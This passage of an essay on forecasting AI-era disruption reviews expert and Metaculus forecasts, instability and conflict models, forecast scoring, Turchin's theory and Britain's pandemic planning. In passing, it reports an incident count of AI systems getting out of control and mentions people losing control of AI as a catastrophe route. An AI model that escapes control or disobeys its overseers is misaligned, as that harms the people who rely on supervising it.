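For several other risks, the institute asked for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

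Some critics think even the slow scenario is too fast, and object that respondents could not choose anything slower. A researcher on the project replied that respondents only pick the closest match, so "slow" also covers a future with less progress than described. This matters for the table below because a forecaster who expects AI to stall has to give answers about a "slow" world in which AI is already quite useful.

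The table gives the median expert's forecasts from the ninth wave. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
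| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | about 67% |

The median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI comes to surpass most human hackers. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median forecast implies growth of 22% a year if AI progress is rapid and 14% if it is slow. If losses kept growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Respondents who expected higher losses argued that AI favours attackers, who can send personalised messages and deepfakes to huge numbers of people.

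These comparisons don't measure what faster AI progress would cause. The two forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion, although almost half the year had passed when the experts answered, and AI progress in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026. Learning that progress will be rapid by 2030 would presumably change an expert's view of how good AI already is. Astral Codex Ten calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts: people want to know how one event would affect another, but the forecast also includes whatever they would learn about the world from the first event.

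The institute measured democratic backsliding by how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies as authoritarian. Two currently are, China and Russia. Without assuming anything about AI, the median expert expects little change by 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies will have become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that five or more of the ten economies will be authoritarian. The eight democracies include the United States, India, Germany and Japan, so the first outcome would be a major political change. Some respondents argued that AI makes surveillance, censorship and repression more effective.

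Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would leave less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute emphasises that the risk of catastrophe is about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. This holds for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 is more than twelve times higher, because the experts consider a catastrophe within five years almost impossible if progress is slow.

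The panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. In the next wave, which ended on 7 July, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat worldwide. They pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had barely changed it. A flat forecast therefore doesn't rule out a great deal of disruption.

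### Why economists expect the economy to stay near its trend

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Unlike in LEAP's first wave, respondents gave their own probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave 14% to rapid progress by 2030, 47% to moderate progress and the remaining 39% to slow progress. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.

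Taking all scenarios together, economists expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are usually closer to 2%. The economists differed more from official projections on labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They expected it to fall to 58% by 2050, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expects about 62%.

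If progress is rapid, the median economist expects labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. The decline by 2030 would mean almost 10 million fewer people working or looking for work, at 2.76 million people per percentage point. Economists attribute about half of the fall by 2050 to AI, and much of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages. They also expect economic growth of 3.5% a year and an unemployment rate of 6%, which is lower than the rate after the 2008 crisis. Unemployment can stay moderate while participation falls because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

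These two sets of beliefs seem to conflict, since economists expect much better AI but little change in the economy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, concedes that they "seem in tension". The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little change:

- Electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity much, and some parts of the economy will still depend on human labour.
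- Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.
- An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and armed conflict could offset the gains from AI.
- No developed economy has sustained growth above 10% a year.

The forecasts are arithmetically consistent. If the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and growth of 3.5%, growth of about 2.3% in the other scenarios gives an average of 2.5%. It is harder to explain why economists expect only 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability only if AI could match people's reliability at no greater cost. A factory owner in this scenario can buy robots that do nearly every job faster than her workers. Slow adoption explains why little would have changed by 2030, when the technology is new, but it is a weaker explanation for 2050. Electrification took about that long, and by then AI could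 itself be helping firms to reorganise.

An economist could reply that law, customers' preferences and energy shortages might still protect many jobs after twenty years. The respondents were also unsure. In the rapid scenario, their 80% ranges for 2050 run from 1% to 7% for annual growth and from 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. At 45.5%, fewer than half of American adults would have or want a job. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, and much less because of how quickly they expect AI to improve. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

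Some economists mentioned unrest, social collapse and war as possible outcomes of rapid progress, but the survey only captures these through their effect on economic statistics. The most popular policy in the survey was a retraining programme for workers whose jobs are at high risk of automation. Almost 72% of economists supported it, but they gave it only a 10% chance of happening.

### What Metaculus expects for jobs

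Labour market forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, are more detailed and somewhat gloomier. The table shows medians from its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) on 18 October, with the middle half of the combined forecast in brackets. Employment figures are changes since 2025.

| United States | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 0% (−1.9 to +1.6) | −0.7% (−6.0 to +3.2) | −3.3% (−12.8 to +3.5) |
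| Software developers | −1.1% (−5.4 to +2.7) | −6.6% (−20.4 to +6.5) | −11.0% (−31.1 to +6.2) |
| Registered nurses | +3.1% (0 to +5.6) | +8.3% (+0.7 to +17.2) | +13.3% (+1.0 to +30.9) |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 7.9% (6.3 to 9.9) | 10.3% (8.3 to 12.4) | 11.8% (9.2 to 14.8) |

Metaculus users' median forecast is that employment will be 0.7% lower in 2030 than in 2025, but they collectively give a 25% chance that it will be at least 6% lower. American employment fell by roughly 6% after the 2008 crisis. Economists expect a fall in participation of about the same proportion in a scenario to which they give only a 14% chance. The measures differ, and a loss over five years would be easier to absorb than one over two, but the 25% chance of losing that many jobs deserves more attention than the median forecast.

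New graduates have the worst prospects. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and the Metaculus forecast for 2030 is almost double that, if Metaculus defines the group similarly. Such a rise would fit the fall in hiring of young people already seen in payroll data. It would be a serious social problem, and perhaps a political one, but it would build over several years.

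Metaculus users expect that if AI stops improving on benchmarks, employment in 2035 will be 0.8% below its 2025 level, instead of 3.3%. This suggests that they attribute most of the decline to further AI progress. Small differences between these forecasts mean little, though. Users expect lower employment in 2030 if the economy is growing (−1.4%) than they do overall (−0.7%), the opposite of what one would assume. Only 29 people answered the first question and 38 the second, so the gap may reflect who took part.

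In 2025, LEAP's experts expected less disruption than Metaculus forecasters did. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. In May of that year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could push total unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median forecasts from LEAP and Metaculus were both far less severe.

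### Rankings of worries and counts of incidents

Surveys of global risks receive more publicity than any of these forecasts, but they don't estimate how likely each risk is. For its annual Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum asks experts and leaders to rate how severe various risks would be over the next two years and the next ten, and ranks the risks by their ratings. If cyberattacks ranked above pandemics, a health ministry couldn't tell whether respondents thought cyberattacks were more likely, more harmful or simply more topical. The ranking could stay the same even if every risk became twice as likely. Later events couldn't show that the ranking was wrong either, because it contains no probabilities.

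In late 2025, 447 strategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries answered a survey for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, and 63% of them expected the world to be worse off in ten years. Like a share of LEAP panellists, that figure measures how common a view is among respondents, not the probability that the world will be worse off. Each pessimist might have been only slightly more pessimistic than optimistic, and "worse off" could mean anything from slower growth to nuclear war. Such surveys are still useful for learning what influential people worry about, which affects what they are willing to fund.

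Counts of AI incidents, by contrast, are precise, but nobody knows how they relate to harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's daily count of AI systems getting out of control rose by about 8% between its peaks in March and August 2026. At that pace, it would double in about four years. But this projection is based on only two peaks, and publicity may have inflated the second. Even if the projection is correct, a government could learn little from it about the number of serious cases, because the count gives a chatbot's minor disobedience the same weight as an attack on a hospital.

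### What nobody has forecast

LEAP's ninth wave included one question about events that kill at least 50 people and another about catastrophes that kill more than 800 million. The biggest gap in the forecasts is between these two thresholds. COVID-19 and the Second World War both fall there, as do most of the shocks that a government could realistically prepare for.

We can fill this gap only with an assumption, so we assume that larger AI disasters become rarer along a power law, as larger wars do. If we ignore events that qualify only through financial damage, the experts' 62% corresponds to an average of 0.97 events with at least 50 deaths by 2050. A 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe corresponds to 0.01 to 0.05 events. A power law through both points gives roughly a 6% to 15% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people by 2050.

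That estimate should carry very little weight. It implies that an AI disaster ten times as large is only 1.5 to 1.9 times as rare, compared with 3.4 times for large wars and about five times for severe epidemics. Forecasters more likely think of a catastrophe as a different kind of event, such as people losing control of AI, rather than as an unusually large accident. If so, their answers about the two extremes are almost useless for estimating the risk of disasters of intermediate size.

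No published survey appears to cover how many crises a government will have to handle at once, either. Separate forecasts of each crisis aren't enough to calculate this. If an AI accident has a 31% chance by 2035 and a banking crisis has a 30% chance, the chance of both is about 9% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere between zero and 30%. Even if a finance ministry with one emergency team knew that both would happen, it would still need to know whether they would occur in the same month or eight years apart.

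The institute could ask about overlap directly, for example by listing ten kinds of shock and asking for the largest number that will begin within any twelve-month period before 2035. AI forecasters could cheaply answer thousands of such questions, including conditional ones about how one shock would change the chance of another. But when the institute tested AI systems about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about them, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed in the Astral Codex Ten post thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

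## How far can forecasts of social crises be trusted?

Researchers can say fairly reliably which countries are most at risk of civil war or political collapse in the next two years, and skilled forecasters do well on precise questions about the next few months. Nobody has a good record of predicting years in advance when a particular crisis will start, and even the best forecasters have badly underestimated progress in AI. But warnings that are usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap.

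### Which countries will become unstable

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents a model meant to identify countries that would become unstable two years later. It covers countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003. Instability meant a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a sudden collapse of democracy or central authority, or a genocide or similar political massacre. Riots and strikes did not count by themselves. There were 141 episodes of instability, about three a year.

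The model needs only four facts about a country:

- its type of government, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- its infant mortality compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts
- whether the state severely discriminates against a minority

The type of government mattered most. Instability was most likely in partial democracies with factionalism, where elections are competitive but flawed and rival blocs refuse to compromise. Their odds of instability were about 37 times those of otherwise similar full autocracies. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies. Inequality, inflation, public debt, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing useful once the model included the four facts above.

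Goldstone and colleagues built the model by comparing 117 countries two years from an outbreak with 351 that stayed stable, matched by region and year. The model correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases. With four years' notice instead of two, its accuracy fell only to about 75%.

They then tested how well the model would have forecast outbreaks from 1995 to 2004, estimating it each year from earlier data only. Of the 21 outbreaks in that decade, 18 happened in countries the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth two years before. The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that included 17 of the 21 outbreaks. The model ranked three of the other four in the riskiest fifth, but four cases are too few to prove much.

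*The Future is a Moving Target* later reassessed the model and found that its predictive power varied a great deal over time and peaked in the decade that Goldstone's team had used to test it. The Arab uprisings account for only part of the decline that followed, according to PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*, and models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict deteriorated too. The causes of instability apparently change, which is a serious problem for using such a model in the years before transformative AI, when some of the causes may have no precedent in the data.

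### Why most alarms are false

Even a good model of rare events produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, each for one country in one year, and a crisis occurs in 20 of those cases. If the model catches 80% of the crises, it raises 16 correct alarms. If it also correctly identifies 80% of the 980 other cases as calm, it raises 196 false alarms. Only 16 of its 212 alarms, or about 7.5%, are correct.

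The real test gave almost the same result. Goldstone's model produced 251 alarms between 1995 and 2004, of which 18 (7.2%) were right. In the matched sample, where a quarter of the cases were outbreaks, 87% of the riskiest tenth became unstable. Among all the countries in the world, about 11% of the riskiest tenth did.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model classified 81% of cases correctly in the test, but an analyst who predicted calm for every country in every year would have been right 98% of the time while missing all 21 outbreaks.

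The alarms were still informative. A country in the riskiest fifth had a 7.2% chance of an outbreak, compared with 0.3% for the rest, which makes it about 24 times as likely. To decide whether to act, let p be the chance that the alarm is right, L the harm a crisis would do, e the fraction of that harm that acting early would prevent, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p × e × L > C.

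If a crisis follows 7.2% of alarms and early action prevents half the harm, acting is worthwhile only when the harm would be at least 28 times the cost of acting. An aid agency that spends $1 million moving food and medicine closer to a border would easily meet this threshold, because even a small civil war does far more than $28 million of damage. The same alarm would not justify evacuating every foreign worker, because about 13 times out of 14 the country would stay stable and the evacuation would have harmed it needlessly.

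The agency could also respond only to the riskiest tenth of countries. A larger share of its alarms would then be right, but it would miss seven of the 21 outbreaks instead of three. Officials also stop listening after repeated false alarms, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Forecasting how bad a conflict will be

Newer systems forecast the number of deaths, which is closer to what an aid agency needs to know. The most prominent is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which uses machine learning to forecast battle deaths for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, develops it with Uppsala University and publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead.

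For 2026, VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which were already violent. Predicting that a war will continue is much easier than predicting a new one, and a planner could have drawn up most of this list from news reports.

The best evidence on forecasting new wars comes from a contest between forecasting models organised by the VIEWS team. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the models scored worse than a "no-change" forecast, which assumes that next month will be like this one. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. *ViEWS 2020*, the team's review of its forecasts from July 2018 to December 2019, concluded that the system was performing well. Both findings can be true, because 87% of monthly country records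 contain no battle deaths. A system can be right about nearly all the peaceful months and most of the continuing wars, and still miss the few new wars that people most want to know about.

A single expected number of deaths also hides the danger of escalation. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both give an expected toll of 1.2, but only the second warrants an emergency plan. In the next contest, Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 teams to forecast the probability of every possible death toll between July 2024 and June 2025. This is better because it lets forecasters warn of a small chance of catastrophe without claiming to expect one, though it doesn't make outbreaks easier to predict.

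### How to score a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as she says they will. For example, events she gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well she distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. It is the average squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

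Suppose two of ten countries have a crisis. Anna gives every country a 20% chance. Ben gives 50% to four countries, including the two that have a crisis, and 0% to the other six. Carl gives 0% to all ten.

| | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| Ben | (4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) / 10 | 0.10 |
| Carl | (2 × 1² + 8 × 0²) / 10 | 0.20 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help a government see which countries are most at risk. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between a forecaster who takes a rare disaster seriously and one who ignores it. If just one country in fifty had a crisis, Carl, who always answers 0%, would score 0.0200, and Anna, now answering 2%, would score 0.0196.

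### Forecasts over months

People forecast political events better than most critics expected, at least over short periods. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a tournament in which six teams forecast hundreds of political and economic events months to a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It combined the forecasts of thousands of online volunteers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the methods that helped, such as practice and starting from how often similar events had happened.

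The project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The average for individuals was 75%, and chance would have given 47%. This measure is lenient, since 51% and 99% count the same and the answer is often obvious in a question's last few days. The Brier scores were also good. AI Impacts compares the best superforecasters to someone who is 93% confident in every answer and right 93% of the time, who would score about 0.065.

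Superforecasters also seem to forecast accurately further ahead than ordinary forecasters. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), their average error up to 300 days before the outcome was smaller than that of users of the company's public website 30 days before it. The company has an interest in this result, and the comparison may slightly overstate superforecasters' advantage, because questions that stay open for 300 days may differ from those that close sooner. But the gap is large, and it fits the results of the IARPA tournament.

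### Forecasts over decades

Very few people have recorded precise forecasts and then waited decades to check them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

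The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They left out countries such as Iceland, whose future was too easy to predict. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Wrong when they gave over 50%, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
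| Wrong when they gave over 50%, borders | 24% | 27% |

Nuclear specialists easily beat the score of about 0.08 that would have come from giving every country the same average probability, and they raised fewer false alarms than other educated people. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, and errors grew 2.5 times faster with time on the border questions than on the nuclear ones. Expertise seems to improve forecasts over decades only on some subjects, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which ones.

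A companion paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, compares pairs of countries in which one acquired nuclear weapons and the other didn't. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave a higher probability to the country that did about 97% of the time. The paper suggests this was partly because the questions were easier than those in other tournaments. Sceptics can also point out that 1997 to 2022 was fairly calm.

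The study is weakest on small probabilities, where people planning for catastrophes most need help. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk, the range the median LEAP expert gives for many AI catastrophes.

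It also shows how forecasters can score well by giving a disaster a low probability. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73 on the ten- and 25-year questions combined, where lower is better).

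Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, under which a forecaster who gives an event probability f loses −ln(f) points if it happens. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost equal (0.998 and 0.903), but their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 3.0. Even under the logarithmic score, forecasters who underestimate the risk of a catastrophe lose points for doing so only if the catastrophe happens.

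### Did Turchin predict the unrest of 2020?

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, forecast in 2010 that political instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the following decade. TIME magazine reported that his model predicted the United States would reach a boiling point around 2020. That year, millions of Americans joined protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol.

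Turchin's theory combines three pressures. The first is popular immiseration, in which wages stagnate while the economy grows, and discontented people become easier to mobilise. The second is a surplus of elites. Low wages enrich employers, so more people acquire wealth and degrees and compete for a fixed number of powerful positions. Some of these surplus elites turn against the system and lead the discontented. The third is a state too indebted and distrusted to buy off its opponents or control them.

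He combines these pressures into a Political Stress Indicator by multiplying them:

stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

Because the indicator multiplies three pressures together, it rises steeply when they all grow at once. If each rises by 30%, the indicator more than doubles (1.3³ ≈ 2.2). Turchin also relied on a historical pattern in which unrest surges about every 50 years. The last surge had come around 1970, according to the science writer Elyse DeFranco. The theory predicts growing pressure but not the event that sets off the unrest, so Turchin did not need to foresee Floyd's death or the pandemic.

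Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against an international archive of political events in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, the United Kingdom and several major western European countries. Turchin still counts the forecast as a success, most recently in Orlandi and Turchin's *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (2025), which applies structural-demographic theory to Japan up to 2050.

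Turchin deserves some credit for publishing the forecast ten years early and getting the direction right. But critics object that it was vague. He gave no probability and didn't say what number of riots would have proved him wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording can make a long-range forecast impossible to score afterwards. The timing is also vague. Turchin says such crises can last from five to 15 years, so a riot in 2012 or 2033 could count in his favour.

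One success of this kind is weak evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose big waves of unrest come every 50 years, whatever the cause, and last ten years each. A decade picked at random then has a 40% chance of overlapping with one ((10 + 10) / 50). Even if Turchin's theory made success certain, success would be only 2.5 times as likely as with a random guess. Someone who gave the theory a 20% chance of being right in 2010 should now give it about 38%.

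The other common objection is that the model is too flexible. Researchers can measure immiseration by wages, height or life expectancy, and surplus elites by the number of lawyers, millionaires or graduates. Orlandi and Turchin report that the model works for about twenty past societies, but the researchers already knew what had happened in those societies when they chose their measures.

Jack Goldstone first proposed the theory that Turchin developed, but when Goldstone and his colleagues tested inequality, public debt and demographic factors across the world, none improved the instability model's forecasts. They were predicting civil wars and failed governments two years ahead, mostly in poor countries, while Turchin was predicting unrest in rich ones over a decade, so their result doesn't refute his theory. The theory is a plausible reason to worry about what happens if AI leaves many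 graduates without the careers they expected, but it isn't a reliable way to predict when a crisis will come.

### Forecasts of AI itself

Forecasts of AI-driven disruption depend on forecasts of AI, and these have been too low. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the AI progress that actually occurred, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

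| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are closer to one mistake than to four, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected direct air capture to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but it removed only 0.01 million. They also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. One possible reason for the difference is that software can improve without anyone building new factories.

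Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The forecasters who were most accurate on short-term questions were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who were least accurate, so the institute couldn't use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, as it had hoped. A government therefore can't settle the argument about catastrophic risk by asking the forecasters with the best short-term records.

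Experts continued to underestimate AI progress after the surprises of 2025. In LEAP's fourth wave, which ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them. The improvement was therefore smaller than it looks, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

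The record suggests giving more weight to the rapid-progress scenario than the median forecaster does, and therefore to the larger risks that forecasters attach to it. It does not justify raising every forecast of disruption in proportion. Better test scores have so far had little effect on total employment, so an expert who is wrong about what AI will be able to do can still be right about how slowly society will change.

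### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting too. In a Metaculus tournament from July to October 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the human crowd and not significantly better than answering 50% to every question. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI systems have since matched or beaten top human forecasters on current tests.

Fast access to fresh data helps on those tests, but there are few past examples of civil wars or banking panics starting, and little useful data for predicting them. Planners also routinely ask conditional questions, and AI systems have done worse on those.

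Nobody can quickly find out how well AI forecasts a decade ahead. Researchers could test a model on the 2010s, but its training data already covers what happened. They could train a model only on text written before 2010, but it would have much less data to learn from, and they would have to keep out every later document. Otherwise they have to wait to see whether the forecasts come true, as Tetlock did.

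For now, AI is most useful for monitoring many places cheaply. A ministry could have a system estimate the risk of unrest in 190 countries every morning, then have human forecasters examine the few where its estimate had jumped, although most of these jumps would still be false alarms.

### Which forecasts can support a plan

How much a planner should rely on a forecast depends on the question as well as the horizon.

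| Question | Useful horizon | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Will a precisely defined event happen, such as a president losing office? | Up to about a year | Deciding when to act |
| Which countries are most likely to become unstable? | One to four years | Deciding where to keep watch and send supplies |
| How will a slow change go, such as the spread of nuclear weapons? | Sometimes decades | Long-term investments, on subjects where experts have a record |
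| When will a peaceful country have a war, or AI make a sudden advance? | None established | Preparing for a range of dates |

Most forecasts of social disruption before transformative AI belong in the last row, so they are poor guides to dates. But some decisions don't need a precise probability. If a contingency plan costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm in a crisis, it is worth having whenever the chance of that crisis is above 2%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 5% and 60% should therefore both want the plan.

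A permanent emergency centre that costs $20 million and would prevent the same harm is worth building only if the chance of the crisis is above 40%. The two forecasters would disagree about whether to build it, and neither has a track record that shows which of them to trust. A planner can justify cheap preparations with quite bad forecasts, but would need better forecasts than anyone can currently provide to justify expensive preparations for one particular crisis.

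## Should one prepare for the likeliest crisis or for any crisis?

A government should usually begin with capabilities that help in many crises, such as a team that can take charge within hours. It should then pay for protection against a particular crisis if that crisis is likely or severe enough to justify the cost. The evidence that preparation works is encouraging but limited, and almost all of it comes from natural disasters and pandemics.

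Planners traditionally use a risk register, which ranks dangers by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, and prepare for the dangers at the top. In capability-based planning, they instead imagine many different crises, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and first fund the abilities that would help in the most crises.

These methods can disagree even when everyone accepts the same forecasts. Suppose that over the next decade influenza has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, a coronavirus 6% and a deliberately released virus 5%, and that all three pandemics would be equally harmful. A stockpile of influenza drugs that prevents 40% of the harm from influenza and none from the others has an expected benefit of 4% of one pandemic's harm (10% × 40%). A contact-tracing service that prevents 25% of the harm from any of them has an expected benefit of 5.25%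 (21% × 25%). If both have the same price, the tracing service is the better purchase, even though influenza is the most likely cause of a pandemic. The stockpile would be better only if the chance of an influenza pandemic were above about 18%.

### How Britain prepared for a pandemic

Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and in 2019 many people at home and abroad thought Britain was among the world's best-prepared countries. In *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, Baroness Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

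The two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in the 2019 risk assessment were an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people in Britain and a new disease that killed 200. COVID-19 had killed about 226,000 people there by June 2023. Health officials had modelled the new disease on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Neither scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

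The influenza plan could have filled the gap if it had included ways to stop a virus from spreading. But the planners treated mass illness as inevitable and concentrated on coping with it. Britain therefore had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. The government also hadn't assessed how a lockdown would affect the economy. Between February and April 2020 the economy shrank by 25%, partly because of the lockdown. According to Hallett, the government virtually abandoned its 2011 influenza strategy as soon as it faced the virus.

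*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, argues that planning for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Britain's pandemic planning is a counterexample. Its planners had prepared for an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people, more than three times as many as COVID-19 killed, but a plan for coping with that many deaths doesn't help anyone trace an infected traveller's contacts. An even deadlier influenza scenario would not have helped, because the planners mainly needed more varied scenarios.

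Putting influenza first was reasonable, since Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the biggest predictable threat from disease. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that compiled the risk assessments, told the inquiry that no government could plan for everything and that her staff could not have handled several pandemic scenarios. She also said the system was meant to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly when something happened. Officials already believed in a form of capability-based planning, but they made the mistake of deriving the capabilities from too few scenarios, using influenza to represent every kind of pandemic.

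Hallett recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood. She rejects some officials' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks. She is probably right, though with more than 200 known diseases that pass from animals to people, the missing scenario was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Her inquiry can't show how many lives a better plan would have saved, and she says only that Britain might have avoided some of the harm.

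### Adapting to AI that is already in use

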